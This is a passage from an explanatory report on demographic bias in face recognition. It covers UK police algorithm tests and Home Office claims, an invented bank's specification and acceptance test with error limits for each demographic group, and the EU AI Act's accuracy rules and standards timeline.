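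This is a much better result than Cognitec's on the same people, but it does not prove that the algorithm has no gaps. The laboratory found the error-free range from the same searches it used to measure errors, so the threshold fits these volunteers perfectly and might fit others less well. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and by the rule of three, finding no errors among 60 people shows only that the problem affects fewer than about 5 per cent of Black women. The laboratory also left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose scores were as high as those of mated pairs.

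Idemia's results also depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 2,010, the FPIR was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women. This ethnic difference was not statistically significant, although a difference between age groups was. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 98.3 per cent of Asian men and 90.2 per cent of Black women. If forces lowered the threshold to get more leads, as they did with Cognitec, a gap could return.

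The Home Office's claims about the new algorithm have grown stronger without a new published test. In December 2025 it wrote that police could use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which the Home Office published in November, described it as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The Home Office had expected the algorithm to be in operation in 2026, but forces will now get it from 2027.

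### Two tests of live cameras

In 2023 the laboratory also tested NEC's live software, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), published by Science & Technology in Policing, reports that the live system had settings at which the differences between groups were not statistically significant. It also reports no variation between groups when police used NEC's software to search stored pictures. Better software for this task therefore existed while the national database still used Cognitec.

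The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers another supplier's live system. The laboratory replayed video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which 401 volunteers walked past the cameras about ten times each. It used a watchlist of 180,000 faces to produce enough errors to measure, then scaled the results down to more realistic watchlist sizes.

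This time the laboratory had a number to work with. The College of Policing, which issues guidance to forces, suggests that live systems should usually raise false alerts for fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. The laboratory applied that limit to the group with the highest rate, Black women, but only where the difference between groups was statistically significant:

| Threshold | Black women, watchlist of 18,000 | Verdict | Black women, watchlist of 1,800 | Verdict |
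|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1 in 1,200 | Equitable | 1 in 12,000 | Equitable |
| 50 | 1 in 375 | Not equitable | 1 in 3,700 | Equitable |
| 45 | 1 in 200 | Not equitable | 1 in 2,000 | Equitable |
| 40 | 1 in 98 | Not equitable | 1 in 980 | Not equitable |

A police force can use this table to see that a threshold of 50 is acceptable with a short watchlist but not with a long one. South Wales Police's earlier limit of 1 in 1,000 covered only the crowd as a whole, so it could not have revealed this.

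The verdict of "equitable" at a threshold of 55 is less secure than the others, and too strong given how few false alerts the test produced. There were only seven at that threshold, from three volunteers, and the published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. If a second Black woman had triggered as many, the false alert rate for Black women with the longer watchlist would have been about 1 in 600, which is over the limit.

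At a threshold of 55, the software found 89 per cent of the volunteers on the watchlist. The rate varied slightly more between deployments, from 84 to 93 per cent, than between groups, although the mix of volunteers also changed from day to day.

### The missing limit

For searches of the national database, the laboratory's criteria allowed a difference between groups if it was "inconsequential" for the people affected, but gave no number for how large that difference could be. The laboratory reported the rates for Cognitec and the groups affected, but did not give a verdict.

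Suppose that in 2023, when the Home Office commissioned the test, the chiefs' council had required an FPIR of at most 1 per cent for each sex within each ethnic group. Suppose it had also required that, at the same threshold, the software miss at most 5 per cent of the people in the gallery from each of these groups. None of the five thresholds in the laboratory's results would have met both limits. At 0.80 and below, there are too many false positives among Asian people and Black women. At 0.90, the software misses too many white and Black people. At 0.85, the only failure is the 1.2 per cent FPIR for Black women.

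The figures of 1 and 5 per cent are invented, and the police could have defended others. They would also have had to state the size of the gallery and the kind of picture. But with any written limits, the forces that wanted the lower threshold back would have had to ask the council to relax one of them. At a threshold of 0.80, the council would have had to accept a rate of about 10 per cent for Black women when the rate for white women was 0.1 per cent, and somebody would have had to approve that in writing and give a reason.

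The limit on misses would have helped the forces make their case. To show that the higher threshold exceeded that limit, they would have had to count the offenders missed instead of the searches that returned no list. If the number was large, the council could have weighed it openly against the harm to innocent people, and might have decided that the lower threshold was justified until a better algorithm arrived. The ICO could have asked for the record of that decision.

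The government plans a law on police use of face recognition, with an independent watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using it. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), this body will take over and extend the work of existing regulators. Independent tests for bias by age, sex and race will be compulsory, and a code of practice will set standards for all forces. The November announcement contains no error limits. If the code neither adds them nor requires forces to search at the threshold at which the software passed, a force could rely on Idemia's perfect result at a threshold of 3,500 and run its searches at 2,010.

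## Writing the full specification and running the acceptance test

The police chiefs had test results for the national search tool but no written limits to compare them with. The bank can avoid this problem by deciding what it will accept before it sees any results. Its brief for the account-opening service is "fast, highly accurate and fair to everyone", and a supplier could claim that almost any software meets it.

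### The brief rewritten

The bank replaces the brief with eleven clauses. The details are invented, but the error limits follow from the bank's costs, and the number of volunteers follows from the size of the errors the bank needs to detect.

| Clause | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Use and users | Adults open a personal account from home with their own phones. The service compares each applicant's selfie with the portrait on their identity document. Any other use needs a new specification. |
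| Overall limits | At one fixed threshold, the FNMR is at most 1 per cent and the FMR at most 1 in 10,000. At most 2 per cent of attempts fail at acquisition. At least 95 per cent of applicants get an answer within 10 seconds of taking the selfie. |
| Limits for each group | Every group meets the overall limits, except that the FMR limit does not apply to skin-tone bands. If a group's rate is more than twice the overall rate, the supplier also presents a plan to reduce it. |
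| Groups and numbers | The groups are women and men; ages 18 to 34, 35 to 59, and 60 or over; lighter, medium and darker skin; and European, South Asian, East Asian and West African origin. Each has at least 1,100 volunteers, who take ten selfies each. |
| Test data | An independent laboratory recruits people whose pictures the supplier has never used for training. They use their own phones and documents, in a bright room and a dim one. The supplier never receives the pictures. |
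| Pass rule | The supplier shows with 95 per cent confidence that every error rate is below its limit. |
| Action on failure | If one group fails, the bank does not release that version. Only the risk committee may change a limit. It records the reason, and the laboratory then tests new volunteers. |
| Fallback | Staff offer every refused applicant a video call within ten minutes or an appointment at a branch. Software alone never gives a final refusal. |
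| Retest | The laboratory repeats the test every year, and before any change to the model, the threshold or the camera instructions. It also does so if the bank enters a new country or a group's share of applicants rises by half. |
| Monitoring | Each month the bank counts refusals, failed pictures, waiting times, complaints and confirmed impostors, by age and sex. It also invites a sample of applicants to give their origin and skin tone. |
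| Public statements | The bank publishes its limits, the results for each group and the number of volunteers, including for failed tests. Nobody at the bank calls the service "unbiased" or "99% accurate". |

Once a service has passed, staff will want to use it for other things, such as logging customers in. The test covers only selfies compared with document portraits, so each new use needs its own limits. The search for duplicate accounts also needs its own limits, with an FPIR of at most 1 in 1,000 at a stated gallery size.

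The limits on transaction time apply to every group because the average can be fast even when service is slow for some people. In the Department of Homeland Security's 2019 test, people with darker skin had slower transactions.

Monitoring catches wrongful refusals much better than false matches. When staff confirm a refused applicant's identity in a video call, they learn that the service made a mistake. An impostor who gets through does not complain, so the bank learns about him months later or never. To measure the FMR, the bank can instead compare each consenting new customer's selfie with the documents of other consenting new customers of the same sex and age band. If 5,000 customers a month consent, that gives about 4 million non-mated comparisons a month, made with real phones and documents.

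The bank can borrow several details for its fallback from NIST's rules for opening accounts (Temoshok et al.). The rules require a service that uses trained staff for difficult cases to tell the public that this help exists. The service must also record why each applicant needed help, what evidence the staff member saw, and the reason for any refusal. These records would show the bank which people the software fails most often. The service may also issue a code that lets someone who got stuck online finish in person without starting again, and it may let another person vouch for an applicant who lacks documents.

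NIST's rules require each service to publish a summary of its test results, which must show how it performed against the limits and for each tested group. For example, the bank could publish this statement, every part of which it can prove: "In a test with 4,400 volunteers, the service wrongly refused 0.4 per cent of genuine attempts overall, and 0.6 per cent among people aged 60 or over."

### A test with one failure

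The laboratory recruits 4,400 volunteers, 1,100 from each region of origin, and makes 44,000 mated comparisons. To measure false matches, it compares every selfie with the documents of other volunteers of the same sex, age band and region, which gives about 2 million comparisons per region. It calculates the upper bounds by resampling volunteers.

Of the bank's applicants, 80 per cent are of European origin, 10 per cent South Asian, 6 per cent West African and 4 per cent East Asian. The overall rates in these invented results are weighted by those shares. The figures in brackets are upper bounds at 95 per cent confidence, which must be below 1 per cent for the FNMR and 1 in 10,000 for the FMR.

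| Group | FNMR | FMR per 10,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.4% (0.55%) | 0.46 (0.60) | Pass |
| Men | 0.3% (0.42%) | 0.28 (0.40) | Pass |
| Women | 0.5% (0.65%) | 0.64 (0.86) | Pass |
| 18 to 34 | 0.3% (0.45%) | 0.42 (0.60) | Pass |
| 35 to 59 | 0.3% (0.45%) | 0.33 (0.49) | Pass |
| 60 or over | 0.6% (0.80%) | 0.62 (0.88) | Pass |
| Lighter skin | 0.4% (0.57%) | No limit | Pass |
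| Medium skin | 0.5% (0.69%) | No limit | Pass |
| Darker skin | 0.3% (0.45%) | No limit | Pass |
| European origin | 0.4% (0.60%) | 0.30 (0.46) | Pass |
| South Asian origin | 0.4% (0.60%) | 0.50 (0.76) | Pass |
| East Asian origin | 0.5% (0.72%) | 0.60 (0.90) | Pass |
| West African origin | 0.3% (0.48%) | **2.40 (3.20)** | **Fail** |

The service also meets the limits on speed and on failures to acquire in every group. But strangers of West African origin falsely match 2.4 times in 10,000, eight times the European rate. The laboratory measured 3.6 in 10,000 for West African women and 1.2 for West African men, so the service would fail even if the test left out the women's pictures. A bank with only overall limits would still release it, since the overall FMR is less than half of what the bank allows.

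The choice of rule affects how many groups fail. Under NIST's 25 per cent rule, the service would also fail on false matches for women, people aged 60 or over and people of East Asian origin, and on false non-matches for people aged 60 or over. All these groups are below the bank's ceiling.

The failure matters because West African customers would be much easier to impersonate, and the bank would have known this before launch. A criminal who chose the best look-alike among 1,000 stolen documents, all from people of his own sex, age band and region, would pass about 21 per cent of the time with West African documents and 3 per cent with European ones. The head of product could argue that the failure is too small to matter. If 6 per cent of the 20,000 impostors a year use West African documents, that is 1,200 attempts, and at 2.4 in 10,000, one succeeds about every three and a half years. But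 that estimate holds only for impostors who use whatever document they have.

### What the bank can do about it

Until the launch, staff check every applicant in a video call. At $10 a call, that costs $20 million a year, or about $1.7 million a month, so delays are expensive. The other costs in this table are rough estimates for the same invented bank.

| Option | Effect on the failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
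| More training data | Helps if the supplier trained on too few West African faces | About $600,000 for 20,000 pictures, and perhaps eight months |
| Correcting the scores | May close the gap without retraining, but the published results are for an FMR ten times looser | Perhaps two months |
| Better capture | Leaves the FMR at about 1.6 in 10,000 at best | A few weeks |
| Stricter threshold for everybody | Brings the FMR for West African origin down to about 0.7 in 10,000 | About 11,700 more genuine people refused a year |
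| Narrower use | Everybody also has to enter a code from a letter, so a false match alone opens no account | About $2 million a year in postage, and several days' wait |
| No release | Removes the risk from the service | $1.7 million a month |

The figure for better capture comes from Wu and colleagues' finding that under-exposed pictures raised false matches among African American women by up to 50 per cent. Even if every West African volunteer's picture had been too dark, correcting for a 50 per cent increase would only reduce 2.4 to 1.6 (2.4 ÷ 1.5).

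The figures for the stricter threshold assume that scores are normally distributed. The threshold has to rise by about a third of a standard deviation, which increases the overall FNMR from 0.4 to about 1 per cent. FNMR rises to 1.2 per cent for women and 1.4 per cent for people aged 60 or over, so the service would exceed its limits on refusals.

The bank could technically pass by sending only applicants of West African origin to a video call. But it would then have to ask every applicant's origin, and only the people the limit was meant to protect would have to wait. Sending everyone a letter avoids both problems, although people without a fixed address would need the fallback.

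In this example the stricter threshold is the best temporary choice, even though it would refuse older applicants more often than the specification allows. About one in seventy of them would need a video call, compared with all of them if the service were not released. The extra refusals would cost the bank about $117,000 a year in video calls. The risk committee could therefore raise the FNMR limit to 2 per cent for every group for eight months while the supplier works on the scores. It should record the end date, because a temporary limit tends to stay in place if nobody has to renew it.

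The laboratory then has to test the new threshold on new volunteers, because the bank chose that threshold after seeing the old results. At $50 a person, 4,400 volunteers cost $220,000. Recruiting them might take two months, during which the bank would spend $3.3 million on video calls. Recruiting a spare group at the start is therefore worthwhile, even if the bank may never need it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

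The AI Act covers the same subjects as the bank's specification but sets no error limits. Two of its articles on high-risk systems are the most relevant.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, take measures against them and identify gaps. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and its statistical properties must suit the groups of people on whom the system will be used. The article does not set a minimum number of people per group, so a test set that mirrors the population could look representative and still include too few people from a small group.

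The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy that stays consistent throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the level and the accuracy measures in the instructions for use. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. *Recital 74*, which explains the article, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. A provider could therefore defend a high error rate for some group by showing that its competitors do no better. The bank's limits are safer in this respect because they are based on the harm that errors cause.

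Companies will not have to follow these articles for another year. The Act's rules for the high-risk uses it lists, which include some kinds of face recognition, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly or if public authorities use it. Systems used by public authorities have until August 2030. A stadium that installs a watchlist system in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for years without following Article 10 or 15.

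The bank's service probably falls outside these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) lists three high-risk uses in biometrics: remote identification, sorting people by sensitive attributes, and recognising emotions. Checking a selfie against the applicant's own document is none of these. The search for duplicate accounts is less clear because it identifies people. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, reads the draft as excluding identification in which the person consciously takes part. Taking a selfie counts as taking part, but the argument is weaker if the bank never tells the applicant about the search. The guidelines are not binding, but authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

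Since July, the 2026 law has also allowed companies that provide or use AI systems outside the high-risk category to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary and follow the safeguards that already applied to providers of high-risk systems. The bank could rely on this to monitor real applicants, although asking for consent is simpler where a sample of volunteers is enough.

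Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act's articles lack. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. To speed up the work, they decided to publish a standard without a final vote if its first consultation went well, and to address the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

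Only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, had appeared by October 2026. It covers the quality management that Article 17 requires, according to the Estonian standards body EVS, so it does not define what counts as accurate or representative. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists the drafts on computer vision accuracy, bias management and dataset quality as still in development in July. Even the finished standards may let the provider set the limits, as ISO/IEC 19795-10 does.

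### Requirements that an assessor can check

Because the Act is general, other organisations have tried to turn its articles into working requirements. The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS separates what an assessor can simply check from what needs judgement in context, and its *Article 15* says that judgement is needed to decide whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms. A company can reduce the need for judgement by writing down its own limit and the reason for it, so that an assessor has something definite to question.

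NIST's rules are easier to turn into requirements because they contain numbers. The Kantara Initiative's criteria now cover logging in as well as opening accounts, and Biometric Update reported that Kantara's spokeswoman described them as "things an assessor can check".

For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists and concluded that people who write requirements have to understand the performance measures and should treat freedom from discrimination as a requirement in its own right. Four interviews are thin evidence, but Amazon's dispute with the ACLU also shows why a specification should state what a threshold of 80 or 99 per cent means for false matches.

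Documentation lets others check whether a service still fits its specification. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) that developers publish a short document with each model, describing its intended uses and its results for individual groups and combinations of groups. The AI Act requires fuller technical documentation for high-risk systems, though the 2026 law lets smaller companies use a simplified form. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. The bank can put a similar term in its contract so that the laboratory can check whether any volunteer appears in the supplier's training data.

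### Objections to written limits

Critics of numerical targets say that teams improve only what the list contains. If the bank had limited only the FNMR, the supplier could have made the picture check stricter, so that the service rejected every blurred or dim selfie before comparing it. The FNMR would have fallen, but more genuine users would have got no answer. The bank's limit on failures to acquire prevents this, but no list is complete. For example, the specification has no error limit for people with facial differences or head coverings, so the supplier has no contractual reason to improve the service for them.

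Small trials with such volunteers partly answer this, and complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. The bank can also pay the supplier for improvements beyond the limits. Without a list, teams still optimise something, as developers did with the overall false non-match rates that NIST's tests rewarded. The objection is a good reason to revise the list regularly, but not to go without one.

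A written limit can also make a use that should not exist seem legitimate. If a police force shows that its cameras make the same number of errors for every group, the public debate may move from whether the police should scan crowds to how accurately they do it. The Home Office already describes its new algorithm as free of bias while arguing for a new legal framework. An opponent of face surveillance could reasonably refuse to help set the limits.

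This objection is right that error limits cannot settle whether a use is justified. That question has to come before any question about accuracy, and the answer should not depend on the test. Likewise, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system that is classified as high-risk, and so has rules to follow, may still be unlawful under other laws. But refusing to set limits does not stop a use that the authorities have already approved. South Wales Police scanned crowds without an error limit for any group. A strict limit can help opponents, because a system that fails it has to stop.

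A company's lawyer may also worry that a missed limit becomes evidence against the company. The bank's records would show that it knew West African customers were easier to impersonate, and a customer who lost money could use them in court. A bank that had never measured the gap could say it did not know.

Ignorance of their errors has protected organisations less than this suggests. South Wales Police lost in court partly because they had never looked for bias. IntelliVision had no tests of its own to support its claims, and its settlement now requires it to keep any test or complaint that contradicts a claim until five years after it last makes that claim. The FTC's order lasts at least 20 years. Outsiders can also find a gap, as the ACLU did with Amazon's service. However, some companies that never measured their errors have surely escaped notice.

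The risk of keeping a written record depends mostly on what the company does after a failed test. If the bank raises the threshold, records why it relaxed another limit and tests again, its files show that it found a problem and acted on it. If it releases the failed version unchanged, the same files are strong evidence for a claimant. A bank that would not stop a launch because the test failed for one group should decide that when it writes the failure clause, because a weaker clause that it follows will serve customers better than a strict one that it ignores.
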